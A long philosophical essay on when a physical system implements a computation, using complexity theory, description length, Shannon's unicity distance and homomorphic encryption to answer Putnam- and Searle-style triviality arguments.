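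In *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, Håstad credits Miklós Ajtai with independently proving a slightly stronger bound and Andrew Yao with proving the first exponential one. Håstad proves that with k layers, the circuit's size must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to a constant multiple of n^(1/(k−1)). This is close to the best possible bound, since there are k-layer circuits of size about n · 2^(n^(1/(k−1))).

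A map that is only approximately right would not rescue the tape either. Håstad (2012) proved in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits* that the answers of a small constant-depth circuit have almost no correlation with parity, so for long tapes such a map would do barely better than random guessing.

The same limit excludes the tape as a prime tester. After two blanks, its label depends on whether 2 or 3 divides the number at the start. Furst and colleagues showed that their theorem also holds for counting 1s modulo 3, or modulo any other whole number from 2 upwards. If an odd binary number has a 0 in every second place, as 10101 (21) does, the remaining places are worth 1, 4, 16 and so on, and each of these leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. So 3 divides the number exactly when it divides the count of 1s, and no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can check that for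 long numbers. A logarithmic limit on memory would have allowed the tape, because a program can test each small divisor in turn and remember only the current remainder.

A circuit with three layers and a polynomial number of gates can add two n-digit binary numbers, according to Furst and colleagues, but no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can multiply them. If we accept every map that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute, a sheet of paper with two long numbers written on it still implements their addition but no longer implements their multiplication. No single limit is right for every computation, because we have to set the limit below the complexity of the computation we are asking about.

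### Universal machines and what is on their tapes

Logicians met an earlier form of this problem before anyone was counting a computation's steps. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine if we write a description of that machine and its input on the tape in a suitable code. If any code is allowed, a machine that halts immediately and changes nothing can count as universal, at least for computations that finish, because we can do the computation ourselves and write the answer on the tape before the machine starts.

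In the 1950s Martin Davis proposed a definition that avoids this. Roughly, a machine is universal if deciding which starting tapes make it halt is as hard as deciding this for any Turing machine. "As hard" means that some computable procedure translates each question about another machine into a question about this one. Turing had proved that no computable procedure can answer all such questions, so the translation alone can't answer them all. Complexity theorists later used the same rule for P, but limited the translation to logarithmic memory instead of requiring only that it be computable.

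The same worry arose again in 2007, after Stephen Wolfram offered a prize for deciding whether a particular machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Alex Smith, an undergraduate, submitted a proof that it is. His construction starts the machine on an infinite tape filled with a pattern that doesn't simply repeat, whereas textbook definitions usually require a tape that is blank except for a finite stretch. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist, objected that the starting pattern might be contributing the universality. Davis's definition couldn't settle the matter directly because the machine has no halting state. Smith's defenders answered that the process that writes the pattern isn't universal, so the machine must supply what that process lacks.

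If an interpretation map is too weak to solve a problem alone, but the map and a physical system solve it together, the system contributes something. It may not be doing the whole computation, though, because two weak parts can be powerful together. For example, a machine whose only memory is a single stack, a pile from which it can take only the top item, isn't universal, but a machine that controls two stacks is.

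### Choosing the encoding

A program that interprets a waterfall takes as input a string of bits describing it, and we could choose bits that already contain the answer. If every description of a final state included a good chess move, the decoding would be trivial. Aaronson replies in a footnote that we assume some encoding whenever we make a statement about a computational problem. Factoring is easy if the numbers are given as lists of their prime factors, but nobody concludes from this that factoring is easy. If we had to solve chess problems to describe the water, we could no longer reasonably say that we were only simulating a waterfall.

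This is convincing about blatant cases, but it leaves open which encodings of water are fair. We may not need to settle that for polynomial-time maps. We can convert binary numbers into decimal ones efficiently, so a map that uses one notation can begin by converting from the other. A family of ordinary encodings with efficient conversions between them is therefore enough, and we don't need to pick a single correct one.

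Weaker maps lose this protection. In binary, a number is even if its last digit is 0. In base three, every place is worth an odd number (1, 3, 9, 27 and so on), so a number written with the digits 0 and 1 is even exactly when it has an even number of 1s. For example, 1101 in base three is 27 + 9 + 1 = 37, which is odd. A constant-depth map needs only the last digit to compute whether a binary number is even, but for a number in base three it would have to compute the parity of the 1s, which it can't do. A limit strict enough to exclude the tape is therefore also sensitive to how we write the tape down.

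The toggle circuit raises the same difficulty in physical form. We have been assuming that its description includes the voltage. If the description lists the position of every electron instead, the map has to do something like counting them. Furst and colleagues proved that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can't decide whether more than half of their inputs are 1. But such circuits can distinguish a small minority of 1s from a large majority, and the toggle requires no finer distinction because there is a gap between its two voltage bands.

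One could describe physical systems by the quantities that physicists measure, such as positions, charges and voltages, each to a stated precision. This convention seems sensible, but it doesn't come from complexity theory, and someone who thinks that all descriptions of matter are equally good will ask why this one should have priority.

### What a user wants and where the computing happens

Aaronson introduces his criterion by supposing that somebody wants help with chess. Searle might well reply that this proves his point, since use depends on users. But the conjecture is about which programs exist and how much time and memory they need, and these are mathematical facts once we have fixed the encoding, whatever anyone wants. The chess example explains why we might care about them.

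A limit on the computing that the map may do is different from a claim about the map's history. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, argues that if Putnam's method works for a rock, it works equally well for a list of consecutive whole numbers. If we pair each number N with the N-th step of a Turing machine, the numbers then "run" the machine. Since numbers obviously do nothing, he concludes that somebody must have carried out the computation elsewhere to construct the map, and that the computing took place there.

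A reader objected in the discussion that the map only has to exist. If somebody had to construct it, a brain couldn't compute anything until someone had paired its states with a program. The objection seems right about Manheim's way of putting it, and it also applies to Copeland's ban on labels assigned after the fact. The limit on computing survives if we state it in terms of difficulty. Even if nobody ever applies the map, every way of getting from the rock's state to the machine's state takes about as much work as running the machine, whereas for a brain there is presumably an easier way.

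Manheim also claims that the map would have to solve the halting problem, which is to tell which Turing machines eventually stop. This looks like a mistake, because we never need to know in advance whether the machine will stop. To find the label for the number N, we run the machine for N steps, and if it stops early we repeat its last state.

Another reader thought "refuting" was too strong, because a criterion that rules out some interpretations still leaves us without an objective way to choose among the rest. Manheim partly accepted this, but answered that one can recognise something that isn't on fire without having a definition of fire. That is a fair defence of the negative result. But the complexity of the map doesn't explain why a rock's experience should depend on how hard its states are to read. At most, it shows which physical systems can be partly responsible for an answer. Someone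 who believes that running a program is enough for experience has to argue separately that only those systems have the experience.

### Finite boards and unproved bounds

Polynomial and exponential growth are properties of families of problems whose size can increase, but a real chessboard always has 64 squares. Aaronson roughly estimates that perfect play on it might take 10^60 steps, which is a fixed number and therefore counts as polynomial. Strictly, then, the distinction between efficient and inefficient maps does not apply to chess as people play it. He answers that asymptotic results would mislead us if the constants involved were often absurdly large or small, but that experience shows this to be rare. In his view, we should accept such results as explanations until somebody shows that a particular case is an exception.

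For some problems, mathematicians have also proved bounds for specific finite sizes, such as the two-layer parity bound. Stockmeyer and Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* gives a more impressive example. It considers a formal language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any circuit that decides which statements of up to 610 symbols are true needs at least 10^125 two-input gates. Even if every gate were as small as a proton, the circuit wouldn't fit into the known universe.

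So no map of feasible size could decide these statements without help, but no laptop could either. The concrete bounds we have concern either problems that no physical system could feasibly solve or very weak maps, such as circuits with two layers. We have far fewer theorems about the programs that people attribute to brains and computers, which lie between these extremes.

The general bounds have a similar gap. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even that a polynomial-time program can do anything that a program limited to logarithmic memory can't. If the two are equally powerful, restricting reductions to logarithmic memory accomplishes nothing, and circuit evaluation is no harder than evenness. Håstad doubted that his methods for shallow circuits would help settle whether P equals NP. The conjecture about the waterfall would be even harder to prove, because it also depends on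 the physics of falling water.

Chess is a partial exception. On a board of n × n squares, perfect play provably takes more than polynomial time. For every n, there is still a labelling of Niagara Falls under which the water always produces the perfect move, because the permutation argument works however hard the problem is. But no polynomial-time program can find perfect moves by itself, so if a waterfall with polynomial-time encoding and decoding produced them, the water really would be solving a hard problem.

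For the unproved cases, Aaronson replies, as he does for complexity theory in general, that even an incomplete theory makes people state what they are committed to. Someone who insists that the waterfall plays chess can claim that an efficient reduction exists, and we can then ask to see it. Or they can deny that the map's efficiency matters, but then the disagreement is about philosophy and no theorem will settle it. This approach seems reasonable, since researchers who rely on modern cryptography routinely accept unproved conjectures of the same sort. But we will usually have good evidence, and only occasionally a proof, that a map is too weak to do the computation itself.

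### Computations that everything still runs

Even the weakest maps can do some computing, so some triviality remains. Any device that keeps a record of its inputs will count as running every computation that the permitted maps can perform on that record, as long as the device has the right outputs. With constant-depth maps, these computations include comparing two numbers, searching a text for a given word and, as we saw, addition.

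A map can also compute a few steps ahead of the system. In the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells changes in steps, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore turn a picture of one generation into a picture of the grid five generations later. So a computer that is running the game also counts as running it five generations ahead, but not a million.

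Most of this is harmless. No theory of the mind says that comparing two numbers is enough to have a mind, and psychological explanations usually appeal to a long sequence of dependent steps, which a shallow map can't reproduce. The sheet of paper that adds is a bigger problem, since people do explain behaviour by saying that an animal or a circuit adds two quantities.

We could exclude it with an even weaker kind of map, in which each digit of a label may depend on at most ten places in the physical description. Such a map can't add long numbers. When we add 1 to 0111…1, the carry travels all the way to the first digit, so that digit depends on every place. But this limit also excludes ordinary computers. To read an item in virtual memory, for example, we have to be able to look anywhere its pointer might lead.

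## How long the map is, how long it runs and how hard it is to find

We can get around a limit on a map's running time by making the map a long enough list. Looking up an entry takes hardly any computing, even if filling in the list took a great deal. The complexity of a map for a single run therefore has three separate measures: its length, its running time and the work of finding it.

### Three maps for one run

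Suppose an automaton with 1,024 states receives a 0 or a 1 at each of a million steps. Without inputs, it would begin to repeat itself within 1,024 steps, so a list of at most 1,024 states would cover the whole run. A short rule determines each input from the step number, and we assume that the quickest way to find a late state is to go through the earlier ones. The physical system is a clock that only counts its own ticks.

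A lookup map for the clock pairs each tick with the automaton's state at that step. Picking out one of 1,024 states takes 10 bits, so the list for a million ticks is 10 million bits long. Looking up a state is quick because the tick count is the address of its entry.

A simulating map reads the tick count and runs the automaton for that many steps. It must contain the transition table, which for 1,024 states and two inputs has 2,048 entries of 10 bits each, or 20,480 bits if the entries follow no pattern. Most tables in use have patterns, so we assume the whole map fits into 5,000 bits. To label the last tick, the map must run a million steps.

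A real computer running this automaton would keep the current state in ten memory cells. Its map says where the cells are and which voltages count as 0 and 1:

| Map | Length | Steps to label the last state |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup map for the clock | 10,000,000 bits | About 20 |
| Simulating map for the clock | 5,000 bits | About 1,000,000 |
| Voltage map for the computer | 300 bits | About 20 |

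The two maps for the clock give every tick the same label, so they are the same function, computed by two different programs, and its description length is at most 5,000 bits. If we allow every map with a description length below 6,000 bits, the clock counts as running the automaton. It also counts if we allow every map that some program can compute in a hundred steps, because the program that uses the list is fast enough.

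We could require a single program to be both short and fast. That excludes the two programs in the table but not a compromise between them. A program could store only every thousandth state, which takes 10,000 bits, and run the automaton forward from the nearest earlier stored state. This program is about 15,000 bits long and never simulates more than 999 steps. Excluding it requires tight limits, which may also exclude real computers with complicated memories.

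How hard a map is to find doesn't distinguish the cases either, if we already know the automaton. Somebody has to run the automaton for a million steps to write the list, but anyone who has the transition table can write down the simulating map immediately, without examining the clock.

### Charging for time and comparing with no system at all

The mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a measure that combines a program's length and running time. A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs, and a task's score is the lowest score of any program that does it. This score is the logarithm of the time needed to search for the program. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so trying each of them as a program for t steps takes 2^L × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is L + log t. Aaronson calls such measures "resource-bounded Kolmogorov complexity"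 and counts them as part of complexity theory proper, unlike plain description length.

The simulating map runs for a million steps, and the logarithm of a million is about 20, so it scores 5,020. The list scores just over 10 million, and the compromise scores about 15,010. Running time hardly matters here, because doubling it adds only one bit. The simulating map would have to run for about 2^9,995,000 steps to score as badly as the list. The simulating map is therefore the best one for the clock by Levin's measure. Its score doesn't look suspicious, because a complicated but genuine computer could easily need a longer map.

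We can tell that the simulating map does the computation itself only by comparing the resources it uses with those needed to run the computation without the clock. Someone without a clock who wants the automaton's state at step 700,000 can run the same 5,000-bit program for the same 700,000 steps. The clock only spares them from remembering the number 700,000, which takes 20 bits to write down. The list fails the same comparison, because anyone who knows the step number can look up the state without a clock. Reading the state from the real computer takes a 300-bit map and about twenty steps, instead of a 5,000-bit program and up to a million steps. This is Aaronson's test for the waterfall, applied to one run instead of a family of problems.

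The comparison is awkward because we usually know only the best unaided method found so far. If a mathematician discovers a faster way to work out the automaton's run, the computer saves us much less than we thought, even though nothing about the computer has changed.

### Why short maps rarely succeed by luck

Code-breaking still provides a good argument for limiting the map's length. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for some other letter throughout the message. The ciphertext KQZ could mean "cat", "dog" or "sun", and we can't tell which from the ciphertext alone. But a cryptographer who finds a key that turns a two-hundred-letter message into sensible English doesn't worry that another key would turn it into an equally sensible message about something else.

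Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out where the change happens. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 2^88.4. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, while a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because so much of a text follows from the rest. The fraction of n-letter strings that read as English is therefore about 2^(−3.2n). If wrong keys produce more or less random strings, then the number of wrong keys that produce English is on average about

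> 2^(88.4 − 3.2n).

This average falls below one when n reaches 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters, a length Shannon called the cipher's unicity distance. At forty letters, the average is about one trillionth. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has used the cryptographer's case to argue that a long record of someone's behaviour will rarely fit two very different interpretations.

We can give the same argument for interpretation maps. Suppose that a system's physical record over N steps consists of N readings, each with 1,024 possible values, and that all 2^(10N) records are equally likely. Take any one-to-one map from records to sequences of computational states. The automaton has at most 1,024 traces over these steps, one for each starting state, because we have fixed its inputs. Since the map is one-to-one, at most 1,024 records lead to a trace, so the chance of success is at most 2^10 ÷ 2^(10N).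 Fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have L bits or less. The chance that *any* one-to-one map of at most L bits succeeds is therefore below

> 2^(L+1) × 2^10 ÷ 2^(10N) = 2^(L + 11 − 10N).

For maps of up to 5,000 bits and a run of a thousand steps, this is 2^(−4,989), or about 1 in 10^1,500. If we find a short one-to-one map that works over that many steps, we can be sure that luck isn't the reason.

The proof depends on the map being one-to-one. A map that ignores the system, runs the automaton and assigns the resulting trace to every record is about 5,000 bits long and always succeeds, so no bound of this kind can hold for it. The step that fails is the claim that only 1,024 records lead to a trace, since every record does under this map.

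The proof also works only if the records vary, and our clock always produces the same record. A map that swaps this record with the automaton's trace and leaves every other sequence unchanged is one-to-one and never fails. It is also short, because both sequences follow from short rules. If we know only that no single record has a probability above 2^(−h), the bound becomes 2^(L + 11 − h), and for the clock h is zero. The bound therefore rules out Hinckfuss's pail, where the agreement was supposed to come about by chance, but it does not rule out the clock.

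Ordinary maps aren't one-to-one; the toggle circuit's map, for example, gives 0.07 and 0.11 volts the same label. But the result still holds if the map assigns an equal share of the records to each sequence of labels. The toggle circuit's map roughly does this if random noise would land in the two voltage bands equally often. A map that ignores the system fails this condition because it assigns every record to the same sequence.

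A long enough list can make any record fit. For each reading in the record, we note how far we must shift it to get the label we want, which takes 10 bits per step. Cryptographers call a key like this a one-time pad. It is as long as the message, so for every message of that length, some key produces it from the same ciphertext. Putnam's map for the rock is a one-time pad in the same sense, and it has no unicity distance.

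### Patterns that somebody could discover

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an element-by-element list, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of its examples is a picture made of 900 dots. Listing the colour of each dot takes 900 bits. If the picture is nearly a row of black bars, describing the bars and then listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer bits.

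In 2006 David Joslin used this idea against Putnam's theorem. On his account, a physical system really realises an automaton if an engineer could discover the automaton by reverse engineering the system. He thought earlier replies to Putnam excluded some perfectly good machines but allowed odd realisations of trivial ones. Kirby lists him with Chalmers and Scheutz among those who recast the theorem.

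Joslin's test is better than the earlier limit on the work of finding a map, because the engineer doesn't start with the automaton. An engineer who probes the computer's ten memory cells for long enough could reconstruct much of its transition table, whereas one who studies the clock will find a counter. Nothing about the clock singles out our automaton, since we can write an equally good simulating map from the clock to any other automaton. However, reverse engineering depends on skill and tools. An engineer in 1900 would have learned very little from a modern chip, though the chip would presumably still have been computing.

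*A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) turns the engineer's task into a mathematical problem: given a physical system, identify the automata it "naturally implements". The motive is that people who want to compute with unusual materials need to know what a material is good for, and Putnam's answer, that it is good for everything, doesn't help them.

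Tyler Millhouse's *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* uses description length to choose among rival interpretations. An interpretation maps physical states to the machine's states, and it also maps the machine's inputs to things we could do to the physical system. It must give the machine's counterfactuals appropriate physical counterparts, and among the interpretations that do, the criterion prefers the one with the shortest description. Including the input map stops us from keeping the state map simple by hiding complexity in how we describe the inputs.

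But this criterion ranks maps by length alone. It favours the computer over the clock in our example only because the automaton's table is long. The prime tester's program is a few lines of trial division, so a map that reads a tape and does the divisions itself is about as short as one that reads the registers of a real prime tester.

Kirby applies the debate to reservoir computing, a method in which engineers leave a complicated dynamical system as it is and train only a simple readout. Suppose the system is a tray of water with two motors that can each shake it. The readout multiplies each of a hundred measurements of the surface by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. We want it to output 1 when exactly one motor has run.

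No such readout could do this from the two motor signals alone. Let the threshold be t and the weights be a and b. Either motor alone should produce a 1, so a and b must each exceed t. Both motors together, or no motor at all, should produce a 0, so neither a + b nor zero can exceed t. But if t is zero or more, two numbers above t add up to more than t. So if the readout succeeds with the water, the water has supplied something the readout lacked. With 10 bits per weight, the map is about 1,000 bits long and runs in a couple of hundred steps, and standard methods find the weights quickly. A tray of water can therefore contribute to a computation, and its map scores low on the three measures that count against Putnam's rock, which are length, running time and difficulty of finding the map.

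### Weights instead of a cutoff

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, prefers to give every interpretation of a system some weight rather than draw a line between good and bad maps. On this view, the moral value of a physical system is the sum, over all its interpretations, of the interpretation's weight times V(c), the moral value of the computation c that it attributes to the system. He suggests making the weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the interpretation's description length, and reducing it further if the transitions are unreliable or the counterfactuals fail.

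There is a reason to halve the weight with each extra bit. The number of possible programs doubles with each bit, so the weights have to shrink at about this rate for their sum to be finite. In our example, the clock's map is 4,700 bits longer than the computer's, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^1,415 (before Tomasik scales each system's weights to add up to 1), and we can ignore it without setting a cutoff.

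If we use Levin's score in place of K, the weight becomes 2^(−L) divided by the running time. The million steps added only twenty bits to the score, but they reduce the weight a millionfold. This matters most for programs like the prime tester, where length doesn't distinguish the tape from the real machine.

Such steep weights give very simple computations nearly all of the total. For example, every system implements an automaton that passes once from one state to another and stays there, since we can call the system's states before noon "1" and its states after noon "2". Tomasik recognizes this and suggests that perhaps simple computations have so little value that their large weights don't matter, or perhaps we should accept that they dominate and that tiny processes throughout physics have most of the moral importance. On the first option, if the map for a brain is only 1,000 bits longer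 than the map for the two-state automaton, V has to be about 10^301 times as large for the brain's computation just for the two to count equally. I can't see any reason to choose such a number except to cancel the weights.

### Which language the bits are in

These lengths depend on the choice of programming language. Putting an interpreter in front of a program in one language turns it into a program in another, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters for very long descriptions. But an interpreter may well take 100,000 bits, far more than the difference between the 300-bit and 5,000-bit maps we have been comparing.

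We can also design a language to make a chosen map short. If we add one symbol to an ordinary language and let it stand for the 10-million-bit list that makes a particular rock run our automaton, the rock's map becomes as short as a map can be. Searle could say that whether the rock computes still depends on an observer, who chooses the language.

The counting argument gives a partial answer. It relies only on the fact that fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have L bits or less, which is true in every language. So if we fix a language before a random record exists, a short one-to-one map has the same tiny chance of success whichever language we chose. Someone who adds a symbol for the rock must first see what the rock does. This makes Copeland's ban on labels assigned after the fact seem more reasonable, because the ban can apply to the language instead of the map.

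The special symbol is also useless for anything else. A second rock needs its own symbol, defined by another 10 million bits, whereas the 300-bit voltage map works for every computer of the same model. If we count the bits needed to specify the language as well as those needed to describe many systems in it, the total for the rock's language is high. This doesn't establish a single correct language, and which of two short maps is shorter could still depend on which sensible language we use.

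### Computing on data that stay encrypted

Dennett's definition allows patterns that nobody can find, and modern cryptography can produce them on purpose. Craig Gentry announced the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme in 2009. Such a scheme lets a computer perform any computation on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, we take a small number that is even for a 0 or odd for a 1, and add a multiple of 101. A 1 could be encrypted as 7 + 707 = 714 or 3 + 909 = 912, and a 0 as 4 + 505 = 509. To decrypt, we divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is even or odd.

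Somebody who doesn't know the key can multiply 714 by 912 to get 651,168. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 21, which is odd, so the product is an encrypted 1. Multiplying 714 by 509 gives 363,426, with a remainder of 28, so that product is an encrypted 0. Multiplication therefore acts on the hidden bits as an AND gate. Addition acts as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Adding 714 and 912 gives 1,626, with a remainder of 10, which is correctly an encrypted 0. Engineers can build any logic circuit from these two gates and a constant 1. In the toy version, the small numbers grow with each multiplication, and once they exceed 101 the remainders are wrong. Gentry found a way to shrink them again without revealing the key.

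A mailing-list post called *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes how to run an encrypted brain simulation. You write the simulation as a logic circuit, turn the circuit into additions and multiplications, and replace each of these operations with its encrypted version. You can then give somebody a file containing your encrypted brain state. They compute a year of its activity and send the file back, and you decrypt it to get the state your brain would be in a year later.

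Suppose our computer runs the automaton in this way with a 256-bit key. With the key, the map is short, consisting of a decryption program and 256 more bits. It is also fast, since reading the state takes no longer after a million steps than after one, so the computer saves us from computing the million steps ourselves. Without the key, we would have to try up to 2^256 keys, or about 10^77. If the scheme is secure, no other method is feasible either. Nobody has proved that any such scheme is secure, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

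If wrong keys produce labels that look random, the short key also means that the encrypted computer almost certainly has only one sensible reading, even if nobody will ever find it. The chance that any wrong key yields forty steps of a correct trace is then below 2^(256 + 10 − 400), or 2^(−134). *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) argues from a simplified version of homomorphic encryption that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human being. Encryption can be ambiguous, as the one-time pad is, but a long run with a short key will hardly ever have a second sensible reading. An argument from ambiguity would therefore need very long keys or very short runs.

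### Whether the encrypted computer runs the program

Aaronson noticed the problem in his 2011 essay. The output of such a computation looks like gibberish to the person who ran it, but anyone with the key can understand it. He asked what this implies for debates about the meaning of computations, but didn't answer the question there. In a later talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, he described a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Somebody runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy, so everyone in our galaxy sees a computer shuffling random-looking strings. The question is whether the simulation produces your consciousness.

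The talk also explores a further condition, which Aaronson finds worth considering but doesn't claim to know is true. A conscious system would have to continually amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting large-scale records, in a way that no digital description fully captures. This would presumably rule out the encrypted simulation, but it would also rule out an unencrypted one on an ordinary computer, so the key would make no difference.

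In a blog post, *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson reports a related case from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key for encrypting more data, but not the key for decrypting them. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload and runs it on the emails without decrypting either. If the simulated Alice has experiences, she reads the emails unencrypted. She can't tell anyone outside what they say, because getting her answer out of the encryption would take exponential time. Aaronson, not Gottesman, calls the case a reductio of the idea that such a procedure would count as solving a hard problem. Aaronson thinks the case raises the question of which physical systems count as Alice, which he places outside physics.

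Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on Aaronson's post, denies that Alice experiences anything inside the encrypted computer. On Kosoy's account, the universe is running a program only if physical history would be different had the program given different outputs, and we use Alice's own model of the world to assess those counterfactuals. Alice can't predict how her choices would change the encrypted computer's states, which look random to her. So by her model the program isn't running, unless she knows the key or has enough computing power to find it.

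This makes the difficulty of finding the map part of the definition of running a program. The encrypted computer then doesn't count as running the program, and neither do systems that only a one-time pad could interpret. But whether the upload has experiences would depend on whether Alice memorised the key before she was scanned, even if she never uses it. That seems hard to believe, and it makes implementation relative to somebody's knowledge, much as Searle said it was.

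Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), argues for the opposite conclusion in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*: an encrypted mind is probably still conscious even after its key is destroyed. She assumes that an ordinary digital computer can be conscious. If we encrypt the computation and keep the key beside the machine, the encryption is just another layer of software, like a virtual machine. She doubts that a company could stop its simulated workers from having experiences by encrypting them. She then imagines moving the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year off. It would be strange if any one of those centimetres made the difference. Finally, she imagines destroying the key, which shouldn't affect a mind that is a light-year away and has no way of observing the event.

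A cutoff on length and running time gives the same answer as jessicata about which program the computer runs. The map with the key built in is a mathematical function, which still exists after somebody destroys the last written copy of the key. Weights like Tomasik's, however, depend on where the key is. While it lies beside the computer, we can treat it as part of the physical system, and the map can read the key instead of containing it. As the key moves away, the map has to specify its location, and picking out one cubic centimetre within a light-year takes about 181 bits. Once the key is gone, the map must include all 256 bits. The weight of the encrypted mind therefore shrinks gradually with distance and ends up about 10^77 times smaller, though nothing has happened to the computer. jessicata mentions a gradual loss of this kind as one way to reject her argument, and points out that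 it would make no difference to behaviour. The loss seems to be a serious objection to such weights, or at least to using them to measure how much a mind matters.

She is interested in what follows if the encrypted mind is conscious. It would then know things, such as what it is looking at, that nobody could efficiently work out from a complete description of the physical world. She sees three possibilities. Facts about minds might go beyond what anyone could efficiently determine even from all of reality. Reality might instead have more computing power than physics, as it would if our universe were a simulation on a stronger kind of computer. Or reality might contain more information than physics, such as high-level facts that a description of particles leaves out. She leans towards one of the last two, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

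The argument appears to depend on requiring a single map for all systems. Each encrypted computer has an efficient map from its physical states to its computational states, which has that computer's key built in. If the encryption is secure, no single efficient map works for every key. Taylor's function from physics to minds has to cover every possible state of the universe, so it is a map of the second kind. An account of implementation needs only the first kind, because it applies to one system at a time. J Bostock, a commenter on Taylor's post, finds the first of her three possibilities the most intuitive, since he sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of his brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Taylor answered that in this case the observer knows all of reality, not only the physics. But an observer could know every fact about a system and still have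 no efficient way to compute what follows from those facts.

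## Simple maps that still disagree

A strict limit on length and running time can still leave several maps, because two maps may be equally short and equally fast. A single logic gate is enough to show this. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate whose wires carry either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts):

| First input | Second input | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
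|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, this is an AND gate. If high is 0, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. Each map needs one comparison per wire, and exchanging two labels turns one map into the other. Both maps satisfy the strong conditionals, since the table covers every combination of inputs. The engineer Ralph Slutz had an essentially similar example in about 1950.

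Logicians call AND and OR *duals*, because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout the truth table of one gives the truth table of the other. Some functions are their own duals, such as NOT, which still takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 0 after the exchange. Fresco and colleagues point out that a circuit built only from self-dual parts is itself self-dual, so exchanging the labels doesn't change what it computes. But self-dual functions are rare. Of the roughly 4.3 billion functions that take five binary inputs to one binary output, only 65,536 are self-dual, and the proportion falls as the number of inputs grows.

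Engineers don't choose functions at random, though, and a binary adder with a carry input is self-dual whatever the length of the numbers. Suppose a three-digit adder receives 3 (011), 2 (010) and a carry of 0, and outputs 5 (0101). If we swap the labels 0 and 1 on every wire, the inputs become 4 (100), 5 (101) and a carry of 1, and the output becomes 10 (1010), which is again correct. The circuit is an adder under both maps, but it computes a different sum under each.

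### Symmetries of a computation

The push-button lamp has a symmetry of the same sort, since exchanging its states 0 and 1 leaves its rule unchanged. In general, let g be a one-to-one relabelling of a computation's states that respects the transition rule T, so that g(T(s)) = T(g(s)) for every state s. Suppose f is a successful interpretation map, so that f(q) = T(f(p)) whenever the system goes from p to q. Then

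> g(f(q)) = g(T(f(p))) = T(g(f(p))),

and the map that applies f and then g succeeds as well. Its program is the program for f plus a few bits for g. Because we can undo g, the program for f can't be much longer than the program for the new map either, and the running times differ only by the time it takes to apply or undo g. One of the two may be a bit shorter, but which one depends on the programming language. So if g is short and quick, no reasonable limit on complexity will allow one map and exclude the other.

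If g doesn't respect the rule, the new map implements a different computation at about the same cost, as with AND and OR. (A utility function and its negative are also about equally short.)

A limit on the length of a map still excludes most ways of relabelling a large circuit. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) lets each wire have its own convention about which state counts as 1. A gate with three wires then has eight maps, all of them short, which make it an AND or an OR with none, one or both of its inputs negated. A circuit with a million wires has 2^1,000,000 maps, but most of them take about a million bits to specify. The limit allows only those that follow a short rule, such as "exchange the labels on every wire".

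### A gate with three voltage levels

Shagrir gets two computations out of one gate without exchanging any labels. His gate distinguishes three levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (over 5 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. To read it as a binary gate, we have to group the middle level with one of the others:

| Inputs, in either order | Output | If only high is 1 | If middle and high are both 1 |
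|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate is an AND under one grouping and an OR under the other. One map uses a voltage threshold of 5 volts and the other a threshold of 2.5 volts, so they are again equal in length and speed.

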